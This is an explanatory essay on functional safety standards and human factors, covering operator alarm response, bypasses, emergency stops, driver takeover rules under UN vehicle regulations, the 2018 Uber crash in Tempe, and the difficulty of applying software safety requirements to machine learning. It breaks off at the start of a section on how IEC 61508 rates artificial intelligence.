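The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 already requires engineers to consider human factors when they identify hazards and design the safety system, as Omron's *In What Ways Do I Need To Consider The Impact Of Human* explains. For a pressure trip, they have to identify and quantify the human errors that could make the trip necessary, such as opening the wrong feed valve. They also have to consider that operators may miss an alarm, leaving the trip to deal with a problem the operators could have solved.

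The third edition of IEC 61508 adds a clause on human factors that applies to the hazard and risk analysis. IEC's 2025 draft defines human error as a discrepancy between what a person did or omitted and what was intended or required, so ignoring an alarm and pressing the wrong button both count. The final draft adds more detailed requirements on competence.

These changes are modest. Ladkin, who had worked on the new text, called it "slightly more detailed" in *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published* (2022) and said it mostly refers readers to existing literature. A separate IEC standard on human factors in functional safety "fell through". None of the changes IEC lists limits how much a designer may rely on an operator.

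### When an alarm response counts as protection

IEC 61511 limits how much risk reduction engineers can credit to plant operators. Its first edition (IEC, 2003) required the hazard analysis to record any credit taken for human intervention. The accompanying IEC guidance lets engineers assume that an operator's response to an alarm makes an accident up to ten times less likely. The limit is tenfold because SIL 1 begins there. To claim more, engineers must ensure that the sensor, the alarm display, the human response and the equipment the operator uses all meet the standard, and they must include the operator's failure rate in the reliability calculation.

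Even the tenfold credit applies only if the operator has a written description of the correct response, training in it and enough time to carry it out. The description should name a specific action that can be practised and timed, such as "close feed valve 12", rather than "investigate high pressure". The time has to cover noticing the alarm, working out what is wrong, acting, and waiting for the pressure to fall. Many companies want at least ten minutes. The operator would earn no credit in the earlier example, where the vessel bursts 40 seconds after its controller fails.

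The alarm must also be independent. Its sensor may not be part of the trip, and may not be the one that controls the process if losing control would make the trip necessary. Suppose a trip fails on 5 demands in 1,000, and its sensor causes 2 of those failures. If the alarm uses the same sensor, the operator hears nothing in those two cases and can help only in the other three. With an operator who fails one time in ten, the chance that both protections fail is:

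0.002 + (0.003 × 0.1) = 0.0023

With separate sensors it would be 0.005 × 0.1 = 0.0005, less than a quarter as much.

In December 2005, the gauge on a petrol tank at the Buncefield fuel depot in England stuck during filling. The operators' level alarms depended on the same gauge, so none of them sounded. A separate high-level switch should have stopped the flow, but it did not work because nobody had fitted the padlock that held its test lever in the working position. The tank overflowed and the vapour exploded, injuring 43 people.

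Responding to an alarm can also add a hazard. IEC's guidance points out that people may gather near the equipment to investigate the symptoms. If a vessel there then bursts, it may hurt more people than the analysis assumed, so responding from the control room is usually better than sending somebody to look.

### How the credit changes the SIL

Suppose dangerous pressure arises 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years, and the company tolerates a burst vessel 5 × 10⁻⁵ times a year, or once in 20,000 years. If the automatic trip is the only protection, the highest failure probability it may have is:

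5 × 10⁻⁵ ÷ 0.1 = 5 × 10⁻⁴

This is in the SIL 3 range. If an operator responds to an earlier alarm and succeeds nine times out of ten, the trip has to act only 0.01 times a year, and the calculation becomes:

5 × 10⁻⁵ ÷ 0.01 = 5 × 10⁻³

The trip now needs only SIL 2, which could save the company a second channel and a more independent assessor. The saving depends on how the operator actually performs:

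| Operator's chance of failing | Demands on the trip per year | Highest failure probability allowed for the trip | SIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credit taken | 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 3 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.01 | 5 × 10⁻³ | 2 |
| 1 in 4 | 0.025 | 2 × 10⁻³ | 2 |

The single-channel trip from the earlier calculation, tested yearly, has a failure probability of 4.4 × 10⁻³, which is just good enough if the operator is given the tenfold credit. If the operator instead fails one time in four, the vessel would burst 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ times a year, more than twice the tolerable frequency. The required level is still SIL 2, so a reviewer who checks only the SIL will not notice the shortfall.

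### How often operators fail

The best-known figures come from a 1983 handbook that Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann wrote for the American nuclear regulator. They estimated the chance that a control-room team fails to diagnose a single abnormal event within a given time:

| Time available | Chance of no correct diagnosis |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | Certain |
| 10 minutes | 1 in 10 |
| 20 minutes | 1 in 100 |
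| 30 minutes | 1 in 1,000 |

The ten-minute figure matches the tenfold credit and the ten-minute rule that many companies use. But the numbers come largely from expert judgement, and the handbook gives them wide margins of uncertainty.

Observations of real crews suggest that having thirty minutes does not always make people so reliable. In a simulator at Halden in Norway, researchers asked 14 crews from a nuclear plant to find and isolate a leaking steam generator. In the straightforward version, one crew exceeded a 20-minute limit. When the usual radiation readings were missing, about half the crews exceeded a 25-minute limit. The crews were trained and knew they were in an exercise, so the difference probably came from the information they had rather than their care or skill.

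An average error rate for "an operator" is therefore of limited use, because the same person can be very reliable with one display and unreliable with another. IEC's *Guidance on human aspects of dependability* (2025) puts less emphasis than the 2010 edition on methods for calculating error rates and more on how an organisation supports its workers. But someone calculating a SIL still needs a number, and a fixed limit of ten is safer than a precise estimate that nobody can verify.

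### Alarm floods and the Milford Haven explosion

A second alarm can make the operator less likely to act on the first. Swain and Guttmann estimated that an operator fails to act on a given alarm 1 time in 10,000 if it sounds alone, 1 in 20 if it is one of ten, and 1 in 4 if it is one of more than forty. The 1 in 4 figure is in the bottom row of the SIL table above. An accident often sets off many alarms at once, so the operator may be least reliable when the calculation depends on their response.

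EEMUA, a British association of industrial equipment users, says in its widely used guide to alarm systems that an average of one alarm every ten minutes is acceptable in normal operation, and that up to ten alarms in the first ten minutes of an upset are manageable. Operators are likely to give up on the alarm system if they get more than 100 in ten minutes. Many plants have exceeded even the normal rate, which amounts to 144 alarms a day. An often-quoted survey by the software company Matrikon found averages of about 1,200 a day in oil and gas plants and 1,500 in petrochemical plants. The survey is old and Matrikon sold alarm-management software, so these averages may not describe plants today.

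The Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales had a far worse flood on 24 July 1994. Lightning started a fire that morning and disturbed several units, but operators kept the catalytic cracker running. A valve that should have let liquid out of one of the cracker's vessels was shut, although the control system showed it as open. Liquid built up and reached the flare system, whose pipes normally carry waste gas to a flame. About five hours after the lightning, a pipe there broke and released about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons, which exploded and injured 26 people.

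Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that two operators received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes, one every 2.4 seconds. Most alarms in the system had a high priority, so the priorities did little to show which ones mattered. The screens also lacked an overview of the process that would have helped the operators see that more liquid was entering the vessel than leaving it.

The flood of alarms was one of several causes. The false valve reading had misled the operators for hours, and the company had changed the flare system's pumping arrangements without properly assessing the consequences. By the last 11 minutes, it might have been too late for fewer alarms to help. Still, any safety calculation that counted these operators' response to one of those 275 alarms as a safeguard would have been badly wrong.

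The investigators also concluded that the operators should have shut the unit down instead of trying to keep it running.

### Shutting down by hand

IEC 61511 requires a manual way, such as an emergency stop button, to operate the shut-off valves or other final equipment, unless the safety specification directs otherwise. The button must not depend on the trip's logic unit, so that it still works if that unit fails. IEC's guidance allows the button to act through the logic unit if equipment has to stop in a particular order and the hazard analysis team agrees.

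The manual shutdown button and the automatic trip usually close the same valve, so a manual shutdown can fail if that valve has jammed. The guidance also warns that an operator under stress may shut down the wrong unit if identical switches for different units are grouped together, so it recommends separating and labelling them.

Hesitation is harder to prevent through design. A shutdown can cost a refinery a large sum, while the danger may still look uncertain. Companies can reduce the pressure to keep running by giving operators clear authority to stop the plant and by not punishing them for stops that turn out to be unnecessary.

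### Emergency stops on machines

Operators can stop a machine in an emergency by pressing its red button. ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, requires the stop to be available at all times and to take priority over the machine's other functions. Some machines lose power immediately, while others brake under control first because cutting the power would let a heavy part coast or fall. The button stays engaged until somebody releases it by hand, and releasing it must not restart the machine.

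Under ISO 13850, an emergency stop complements guards and other safeguards, and European machinery law forbids using it as a substitute for them. This is mostly because people react too slowly. Machine designers commonly assume that a hand moves at two metres per second, so a hand 30 centimetres from a press reaches it in 0.15 seconds. Nobody could see the danger and press a button in that time. A light curtain, which stops the press when a hand breaks a beam, can act in time if it is far enough from the press. The injured person may also be unable to reach the button, and a colleague who presses it can only limit the harm.

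An emergency stop is most useful against dangers that other safeguards miss, such as a loose sleeve caught in a conveyor or a machine that starts making an alarming noise.

### Bypassing a trip for maintenance

Technicians often have to test or repair a trip while the plant is running. To avoid shutting the plant down, they bypass the trip, for example by making the logic unit ignore a sensor. The plant then temporarily loses some or all of its automatic protection.

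IEC 61511 requires key locks or passwords on bypass switches, and an alarm or procedure that alerts the operator to the bypass. Bypasses should leave alarms and manual shutdown working. The 2016 edition also requires a limit on how long a bypass can last. According to Kenexis, an engineering consultancy, that limit should be based on the repair time or test interval engineers assumed when they calculated the SIL.

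A forgotten bypass can do more damage than all the hardware faults in the calculation. For the same yearly-tested trip, adding the share of the year that it spends bypassed to its failure probability gives:

| Time in bypass per year | Chance that the trip is unavailable | SIL range |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4 × 10⁻³ | SIL 2 |
| One day | 7.1 × 10⁻³ | SIL 2 |
| One week | 2.4 × 10⁻² | SIL 1 |

The plant therefore needs other protection during the bypass. Control Global's *Latest IEC 61511 second edition updates* describes compensating measures as necessary whenever a safety function is out of service while the hazard is present. The plant might, for example, reduce the pressure or station an operator at the feed valve.

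The standard is less clear about how strong these measures must be. If a trip with no spare channel was faulty, the 2003 edition allowed the plant to keep running during repairs only if other measures reduced risk at least as much as the working trip. An operator watching a gauge would rarely have met that requirement, because a SIL 2 trip makes an accident at least 100 times less likely, while an ordinary alarm response is counted as making it at most ten times less likely. The 2016 edition instead requires measures that maintain safe operation, and notes that a prompt repair may sometimes be enough. This gives plants useful flexibility but also makes weak measures easier to justify.

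### Resetting after a trip

Once a trip has closed the feed valve, the valve must stay closed until someone resets it, unless the specification states otherwise. Without this requirement, the feed could resume as soon as the pressure fell, and the vessel could go through the same emergency repeatedly.

The reset gives the operator a chance to find out why the trip acted, but they may not investigate. An operator who has seen several false trips may assume that this one is false too and restart a plant that still has a fault. Some companies put the reset in the control room, and others put a latch on the equipment itself. With a latch, someone has to go to the valve, where they might notice a leak but are also close to the hazard. In either case, a written rule that the operator must identify the cause before restarting is useful, especially if managers accept the lost production.

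### Whether operators should be able to override

Operators can handle faults that the designers never considered. They can smell a leak where there is no sensor, or notice that two instruments give conflicting readings. A trip responds only to the conditions in its specification, so if operators could not intervene, the plant would have no defence against faults outside that specification.

But operators also override automatic protection that is working. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, emergency pumps started automatically as the reactor lost cooling water through a valve stuck open. The operators misread their instruments, believed the system held too much water and reduced the flow from the pumps. About half of the reactor core melted.

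Most overrides are more ordinary. In 2006 the German accident insurers' association published a survey of workplace safety specialists, who estimated that staff had permanently or temporarily defeated about 37% of the protective devices on metalworking machines. Even as an estimate, that is too high to blame on a few reckless workers. People often defeat a guard because it slows their work or makes it impossible to set up the machine. Since stricter rules will not help much in those cases, the better remedy is probably a guard that suits the job.

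Under IEC 61511, an operator can stop the plant with one button but needs a key or password to disable a trip. This works well where stopping is safe, because a mistaken stop usually means only lost production.

It works less well where safety depends on something continuing to run. In June 1985 the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio lost its main supply of water to the steam generators, which cool the reactor. An operator tried to start the backup supply before the automatic system did, but pressed the wrong two buttons and activated a different protection, which closed valves and cut off the backup water to both steam generators. The backup pumps then shut themselves down for another reason, and some of the valves would not reopen from the control room. Staff ran to the equipment, opened valves and restarted pumps by hand, and restored the water before the reactor core was damaged.

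## What drivers are relied on to do

Plant operators often have minutes to respond to an alarm, but a driver may have only a second or two. ISO 26262 accounts for the driver's reaction through the controllability rating, which affects how dependable the electronics must be. It doesn't set the force a driver needs to overrule automatic steering, or how long a car must wait for a driver who does not respond. In Europe, Japan and many other places, UN vehicle regulations set those limits.

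### How UN rules and ISO 26262 fit together

The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts the forum where governments agree on these regulations. Countries that apply a regulation under a 1958 treaty use it for type approval and recognise each other's approvals. The United States is not a party to that treaty.

A UN regulation sets out how the vehicle must respond when the driver acts, and ISO 26262 determines how carefully developers must build the parts that produce that response. Gradin and Ortman applied a draft of ISO 26262 to a Scania truck that steers itself to avoid rear-end collisions. They began by defining the system, including its legal requirements. If one of these is that the driver can overrule the steering, the software that recognises the driver's input can fail in two ways, and the hazard analysis has to rate both. The software can miss a real input, so that the driver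 has to steer against the system, or it can detect an input that never happened, so that the system stops steering when the driver isn't steering either.

| UN regulation | System | Driver's role |
|---|---|---|
| 79 | Emergency steering | Can overrule the system with limited force |
| 131 and 152 | Emergency braking | Gets a warning and can interrupt the braking |
| 171 | Assisted driving | Must supervise all the time |
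| 157 | Automated lane keeping | May stop watching the road but must take over on request |
| 185 (draft) | Automated driving in general | Depends on whether the system needs a person as a fallback |

### Overruling emergency steering and braking

Under UNECE Regulation 79, the driver must be able to overrule an emergency steering function with a force of no more than 50 newtons, roughly the force needed to hold up a five-kilogram bag. In an earlier proposal for the same regulation, UNECE (2004) gives an unforeseen object in the road as an example of why a driver might want to do so.

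An emergency braking system detects a likely collision, warns the driver and then brakes, according to UNECE's introduction to Regulation 152 for cars and vans. For a collision with a vehicle ahead, the warning normally has to come at least 0.8 seconds before the braking. If the danger appears too late for that, the system may warn and brake at the same time. It brakes even if the driver does nothing.

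The driver can interrupt both the warning and the braking by doing something that shows awareness of the danger, such as pressing the accelerator to the floor. Regulation 131, for lorries and buses, follows the same principle. Under its 2014 text (EUR-Lex), the driver can also override the system by steering. *Automatic Emergency Braking Systems (AEBS) for Heavy Vehicles* (Seiniger, 2021) explains that drivers can override the system because its calculation of the crash may be wrong.

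### Supervising an assisted car

Many new cars can steer and control their speed for long periods while the driver supervises. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) requires such a car to monitor the driver's hands and eyes. Above 10 km/h, these are the latest times at which it must respond to a driver who keeps looking away:

| Time since the driver looked away | Response | Distance covered at 130 km/h |
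|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Request to look at the road | 181 m |
| 8 seconds | Stronger request, with sound or vibration | 289 m |
| 13 seconds | Instruction to take control | 469 m |
| 18 seconds | Car starts to bring itself to a safe stop | 650 m |

A car may respond sooner, but if its manufacturer uses the full five seconds allowed, the car can travel 181 metres at motorway speed before the first warning. Some delay is reasonable, because drivers have to check their mirrors and a warning after every brief glance would annoy them. But five seconds seems long at that speed, since the system depends on the driver to notice what it misses.

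Regulation 171 also requires the driver's approval for some manoeuvres. In a "driver-confirmed manoeuvre", the car proposes a lane change, for example, and may not begin until the driver agrees. If the driver doesn't answer, the car stays in its lane. This is usually safe, whereas a car that needs to brake in an emergency can't safely wait for an answer. Even after the driver agrees, the car must check that the lane is free. The regulation also allows the car to start some manoeuvres by itself, with at least three seconds' notice where possible.

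### Taking over from an automated car

With automated lane keeping, the driver may stop watching the road. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) allows this at up to 130 km/h on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The system must handle every situation while it is on, including failures. If a collision is imminent, it must brake as hard as necessary without waiting for the driver's approval.

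The system prompts the driver to take over when it can't continue, for example because of roadworks or a missing lane marking. It also prompts the driver if they leave the seat for more than a second or undo the seat belt. The prompt must include a visual signal and a sound or vibration, and the car must switch off any film or game on its built-in screens. The warning must become stronger and include vibration within four seconds.

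If the driver still does not respond, the car begins a "minimum-risk manoeuvre", which brings it to a standstill in the safest place it can reach. The manoeuvre must not start until at least ten seconds after the request, except in a severe failure, when it may start immediately. At a constant 130 km/h, the car covers 361 metres in those ten seconds. Braking at 4 m/s², the limit the system should normally aim to respect, takes another 163 metres. The system must therefore be able to drive safely without help for more than half a kilometre, though it may slow down earlier.

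The car must also check that someone is available to take over. It must treat the driver as unavailable unless at least two signs, such as blinking and a deliberate head movement, have shown in the last 30 seconds that the driver is available. If the driver is deemed unavailable, the car gives a warning for up to 15 seconds before formally asking the driver to take over. With the longest times allowed, a driver who falls asleep right after the last check could sleep for 55 seconds before the car begins to stop, and the car would cover about two kilometres in that time. This is tolerable only because the system must be able to drive without supervision, unlike the system in an assisted car.

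Drivers can take control earlier by steering, if they use enough force for long enough to rule out an accidental touch. They can also brake harder than the system does. But the car may delay switching the system off during an emergency manoeuvre, and it may reduce or ignore any driver input that would cause an imminent collision.

### The new regulation on automated driving

On 24 June 2026 the UN forum approved two texts, which UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) called the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. Regulation 185 is for countries that use the 1958 treaty. The other text is a global technical regulation under a separate 1998 treaty, which includes the United States. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start bringing the global technical regulation into its own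 law, but may decide that it cannot.

Regulation 185 is not yet in force. A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gave governments six months to object, so the regulation can take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. It fails if more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* gives an expected start about a month after the vote, which conflicts with the notice.

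The new rules distinguish systems that need a "fallback user" from those that do not, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the car security company AUTOCRYPT. A system that needs one must check that the person is ready before handing over control. If nobody is available or the person doesn't respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a safe, controlled state. Meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) say the drafts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring of cars in use than on tests with fixed pass marks. This brings the law closer to ISO 26262's methods and makes approval depend more on the competence of whoever reads the safety case.

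The forum also amended about ninety existing regulations at the same meeting. The Council of the EU's list of planned changes included all five of the older regulations described above, so their details may differ in later versions.

### How long drivers take

In 2019 Bo Zhang and four colleagues combined 129 experiments on how quickly drivers take over from automation. Takeover time is usually measured from the request to take over, or from the event that makes a takeover necessary, to the driver's first action, such as braking or turning the wheel. The average across 520 conditions was 2.72 seconds. At 130 km/h, a car covers about 98 metres in that time.

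Drivers were slower to take over when they held a phone or tablet, or did another task that needed their eyes. They were faster when the situation was urgent, when the request included sound or vibration, and when they had already taken over once in the same experiment. The effect of practice suggests that the average takeover time understates how long a driver would need for a first real takeover after months of uneventful trips. Most of the experiments also took place in simulators, where participants know something is likely to happen.

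An average also gives little information about the slowest drivers, on whom safety depends. Zhang and colleagues found that takeover times varied more between drivers in conditions where the average was longer. In a 2017 simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, 26 drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over when there was no urgency.

| Takeover time | Distance at 50 km/h | Distance at 130 km/h |
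|---|---|---|
| 1.9 seconds (fastest in the 2017 study) | 26 m | 69 m |
| 2.72 seconds (2019 average) | 38 m | 98 m |
| 10 seconds (minimum wait in Regulation 157) | 139 m | 361 m |
| 25.7 seconds (slowest in the 2017 study) | 357 m | 928 m |

Ten seconds is enough time for most drivers to take back control, but not for the slowest. That is acceptable if the car can stop by itself, so having this minimum-risk manoeuvre matters more than exactly how long the car waits for the driver.

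A driver who has taken back the controls may still drive poorly. Christian Gold and colleagues found in 2013 that drivers with five seconds to avoid an obstacle reacted sooner than drivers with seven, but generally made worse decisions. Natasha Merat and colleagues found in 2014 that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering after automation handed over control.

Watching the road does not guarantee a response either. In a test-track study that Trent Victor and colleagues reported in 2018, 76 people supervised a highly reliable but imperfect system. At the end, the car headed for an obstacle without braking or steering. Twenty-one participants hit it while looking at it, apparently because they expected the car to avoid it. Regulation 171's hand and eye checks would not have caught this, and UNECE acknowledges that such monitoring cannot directly assess whether a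 driver's mind is on the task.

### The one-second pause in Tempe

Uber's test cars once had a deliberate pause before emergency braking, partly to give a human time to act. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of these cars, a modified Volvo XC90, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to supervise. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated and reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data:

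| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The software switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | It classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | It classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's path, and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It classified her as a bicycle fully in the car's path, recognised an emergency and began the pause |
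| 0.2 | The pause ended, and the car sounded an alert and started to slow down gently |
| 0.02 | The operator took hold of the steering wheel |
| 0 | The car hit Herzberg at about 63 km/h |

The software detected the pedestrian early enough for the car to stop, but it did not predict that she would cross the car's path. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect her steady movement across the road. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside marked crossings.

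Uber called the pause "action suppression". For one second after recognising an emergency, the software held back its planned braking while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber introduced the pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. When the pause ended, the car braked as hard as its software allowed only if this could prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise it alerted the operator and slowed down gradually.

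A rough calculation gives an idea of how much the two rules mattered. Suppose the car was travelling at a constant 64 km/h, began to apply its brakes 1.2 seconds before impact and, after a 0.2-second delay in the brakes, slowed at 7 m/s². It would have reached Herzberg at about 30 km/h, a speed that pedestrians usually survive, and she would have had slightly longer to get out of the way. But because the car could not have stopped in time, the second rule would still have prevented hard braking, so removing only the pause might have changed little.

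The operator was looking down for most of the six seconds before the impact, and looked up about one second before it. Her phone was streaming a television programme. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also blamed Uber's weak safety culture, including poor supervision of operators. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one the previous autumn. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

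The one-second pause was a poor way to involve a human, even an attentive one. The car gave no signal when the pause began, so the operator could use it only if she had already seen the danger herself. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for anyone to respond.

Still, the pause was not the main reason for the crash. Uber later removed it and improved the recognition software. In a simulation of the crash, the new version identified a pedestrian 88 metres away and began to brake more than four seconds before the original time of impact, a much larger gain than the one second from removing the pause. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the crash with that system on. The car avoided the collision in 17 and hit the pedestrian at less than 16 km/h in the other three.

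The case is also weak evidence about approval steps in finished products. The car was a prototype, and its software acted by itself after the one-second pause, without needing anyone's approval.

### False braking and late braking

Uber's concern about false alarms was legitimate, because every emergency braking system has to balance braking for no reason against braking too late. If a car approaches a stationary obstacle at speed v and can brake at a deceleration a, the last moment at which braking alone prevents a collision is this long before impact:

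time = v ÷ 2a

A driver may also steer around the obstacle. If the car has to move sideways by a distance y and can accelerate sideways at b, the last moment for that is:

time = √(2y ÷ b)

The second time does not depend on speed. With braking at 8 m/s², a sideways movement of 1.8 metres at 5 m/s², and no delays, the results are:

| Speed | Last moment to brake | Last moment to steer |
|---|---|---|
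| 30 km/h | 0.5 seconds | 0.8 seconds |
| 50 km/h | 0.9 seconds | 0.8 seconds |
| 80 km/h | 1.4 seconds | 0.8 seconds |
| 130 km/h | 2.3 seconds | 0.8 seconds |

At 130 km/h, a system must therefore brake about 1.4 seconds before the driver's last chance to steer if it is to prevent the collision. It often can't tell whether the driver is about to change lanes. If it waits, it brakes unnecessarily less often but hits real obstacles at a higher speed. Seiniger writes that systems typically brake one to two seconds before the calculated crash. On the same assumptions, a car that starts braking two seconds before the calculated crash hits the obstacle at 44 km/h, and one that starts a second later hits it at 97 km/h.

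False braking is hard to avoid because real emergencies are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car meets one real emergency in ten years and 5,000 harmless situations a year that look slightly like one, such as a parked car on the outside of a bend. If the system brakes for the real emergency and for only one in every 10,000 of the harmless situations, five of its six emergency stops in those ten years will still be mistakes.

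Most false stops harm nobody, but a driver following closely may run into the back of the car. False stops also make owners distrust the system. In February 2022 NHTSA opened an investigation into about 416,000 Teslas after 354 complaints of unexpected braking, often at motorway speed. The 2014 text of Regulation 131 on EUR-Lex says that false braking should not lead drivers to switch the system off.

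Better sensors and software can reduce both kinds of error. In January 2025 a partnership of carmakers and NHTSA published a study of millions of crashes in the United States. It estimated that emergency braking had reduced the rate at which cars hit the vehicle in front by 46% in models from 2015 to 2017 and by 52% in those from 2021 to 2023. These figures do not measure how often the systems braked for no reason.

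UN delegates are still working on both false activations and missed detections in emergency braking systems. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 152* lists a French paper from September 2025 on false activation and driver intervention. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for improvements to the AEBS Regulations* (2025) records a German proposal from the same month to work on detecting pedestrians at night.

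Designers can also have the car warn the driver before it brakes, because an unnecessary warning does less harm than an unnecessary stop. This is better than pausing silently for a second, as Uber's system did, as long as the car brakes at the right moment whether or not the driver reacts. But too many warnings would cause the same trouble as a flood of alarms in a control room.

### Whether drivers should be able to overrule a correct action

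If most emergency stops were false, as in the invented example, a driver who cancelled one would usually be right. Like a plant operator, the driver may notice something the sensors miss, such as that the "obstacle" is a plastic bag. It would also be unfair to prevent drivers from controlling the car as long as the law holds them responsible for it.

But on the rare occasions when a driver cancels a correct stop, somebody could be killed, whereas cancelling a false stop prevents some annoyance and a small risk of a rear-end collision. Some drivers also panic and press the accelerator when they mean to brake, and under Regulation 152 a hard press can interrupt emergency braking when it is needed.

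Regulation 157 treats the brake and accelerator pedals differently. A driver who brakes harder than the automated system must always get the extra braking. The regulation allows, but does not require, the accelerator to override the system, and any override must still comply with its other safety rules. This is a sensible compromise because braking too much is usually safer than accelerating too much, although extra braking is not always safe with a lorry close behind.

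The exception for inputs that would cause a collision is harder to judge. It protects people from a driver who wakes suddenly and pulls the wheel towards another car. However, the system that decides whether to ignore the driver may itself have misjudged the situation. If it wrongly detects a car in the next lane, it could stop the driver from avoiding a real obstacle ahead. The exception therefore makes the road safer only if the system is wrong less often than drivers are in such emergencies. Manufacturers need evidence of that, but these emergencies are rare and difficult to reproduce in a test.

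## Why machine learning does not fit the original requirements

An emergency braking system may rely on a neural network to detect pedestrians. Developers train the network on many labelled images instead of writing rules for recognising a person. A training program adjusts millions of numbers, called weights, until the network's answers mostly match the labels. Both standards call for engineers to check software against written specifications, but engineers have very little written specification to check the weights against.

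### What the software requirements assume

Part 3 of IEC 61508 and Part 6 of ISO 26262 cover software. Under both, engineers write the safety requirements, refine them into a design for each small unit of the program, write the code, and then test each stage against its description.

Suppose the specification for a pressure trip requires the valve to close if the pressure exceeds 10 bar. An engineer can trace that requirement to the line of code that compares the pressure with 10, and trace the line back to the requirement. A colleague can read the line and notice if the number is 16 instead.

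Engineers also measure structural coverage, the share of the code that the tests have run. Full statement coverage means every statement has run at least once, and full branch coverage means every decision has gone both ways. The strictest measure, modified condition/decision coverage, also requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If the trip acts when the pressure is high and the bypass is off, three tests are enough: one where it acts, one with only the pressure changed, and one with only the bypass changed. Both standards highly recommend this measure only at their strictest level, SIL 4 or ASIL D.

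Many smaller rules exist to make such checks possible. In the first edition of Part 7, IEC (2000) advises against variables whose memory location the program chooses at run time, because no compiler can check that choice in advance. The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023), a guide for assessors, calls for a validation test for every software safety requirement and a design that people other than its developers can understand.

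### A pedestrian detector, requirement by requirement

A pedestrian detector consists of ordinary code and learned weights. The code reads the image, multiplies and adds numbers, and passes on the result. The same code would run just as well with weights trained to recognise cats. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 also distinguishes between code and learned weights when it reviews each technique in IEC 61508-3. India adopted the report unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

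| Requirement | Code that runs the network | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| Written specification | Applies | Only a partial one is possible |
| Traceability | Applies | Possible for data and tests, but not for individual weights |
| Review of the logic | Applies | No readable steps to review |
| Structural coverage | Applies | Easy to achieve, but says little |
| Protection against hardware faults | Applies | Applies to the stored numbers |

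A complete specification would have to state which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, examine what a partial one could cover. A standing figure with a head, a torso, two arms and two legs is almost certainly a pedestrian, but requiring all of these would exclude somebody in a wheelchair. An object more than 8 feet (2.4 metres) tall is almost certainly not a pedestrian, but a shorter one could be a postbox. Developers can also require the answer to stay the same when the figure moves slightly across the picture or when it snows. Such rules cover an unlimited number of images but leave many undecided. They also rely on words such as "leg", which is as hard to define in pixels as "pedestrian".

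The training images can't replace the specification. They are a finite sample and may include very few of the rare cases that matter most, such as a child running out from behind a bus. A good score on them shows only that training worked, because training fitted the weights to those same images.

Some safety functions avoid the problem. Salay and Czarnecki point out that engineers can precisely specify "detect obstacles within 10 metres" and program it using radar or lidar. A car that only has to avoid a collision may not need to identify the obstacle, although the type of obstacle can matter for predicting where it will go, as Uber's crash in Tempe showed. The task can be easier to define in factories, and TR 5469 cites existing standards for sensors that detect people near machines. These standards specify, for example, how accurately a certain number of pixels or measurements must respond,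 whatever technology the sensor uses.

Developers can only partly trace a requirement such as "detect pedestrians" through a machine learning system. They can link it to a requirement for the training data, such as a minimum number of wheelchair users photographed at night, and from there to test results, but not to particular weights, because one weight can affect the model's output for many kinds of object.

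Reviewers who open a network's weights file find millions of decimal numbers. Researchers have developed tools that help, such as heat maps showing which parts of an image influenced the network's answer. However, Salay and Czarnecki warn that some tools produce only a plausible justification, like one a human might give. An explanation is useful safety evidence only if it describes how the network actually reached its answer.

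Structural coverage, the share of the code that the tests run, means little for a neural network. The code performs much the same multiplications and additions for every image, so testing with a single photograph may run nearly all of it. The tests would then reach almost full coverage without showing whether the network recognises a wheelchair. Researchers have proposed substitutes such as neuron coverage, the share of the network's units that the tests activate. But Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues found in 2020 that test sets with higher neuron coverage did not reliably find more defects, and sometimes found fewer.

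The hardware requirements still apply in full. If a fault in a memory chip changes a stored weight, an error-detecting code can reveal it, as with any other stored number. But if training produced the wrong weight, the code finds no error, because the memory holds the value the developers put there.

Machine learning also conflicts with how ISO 26262 treats test failures. Under the standard, tests should show that a software unit meets its specification, so every failed test is serious, at any ASIL. Programmers can normally correct an error on a known input in conventional code, but a trained network typically gets some of its test images wrong, and retraining it to fix those may cause errors on others.

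### How IEC 61508 rates artificial intelligence

People sometimes say that IEC 61508 bans AI. Lundteigen, in *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, for example, writes that the 2010 edition "does not permit" its use. The standard's wording is much narrower. Table A.2 of Part 3, which lists techniques for software architecture, has an entry called "Artificial intelligence – fault correction":

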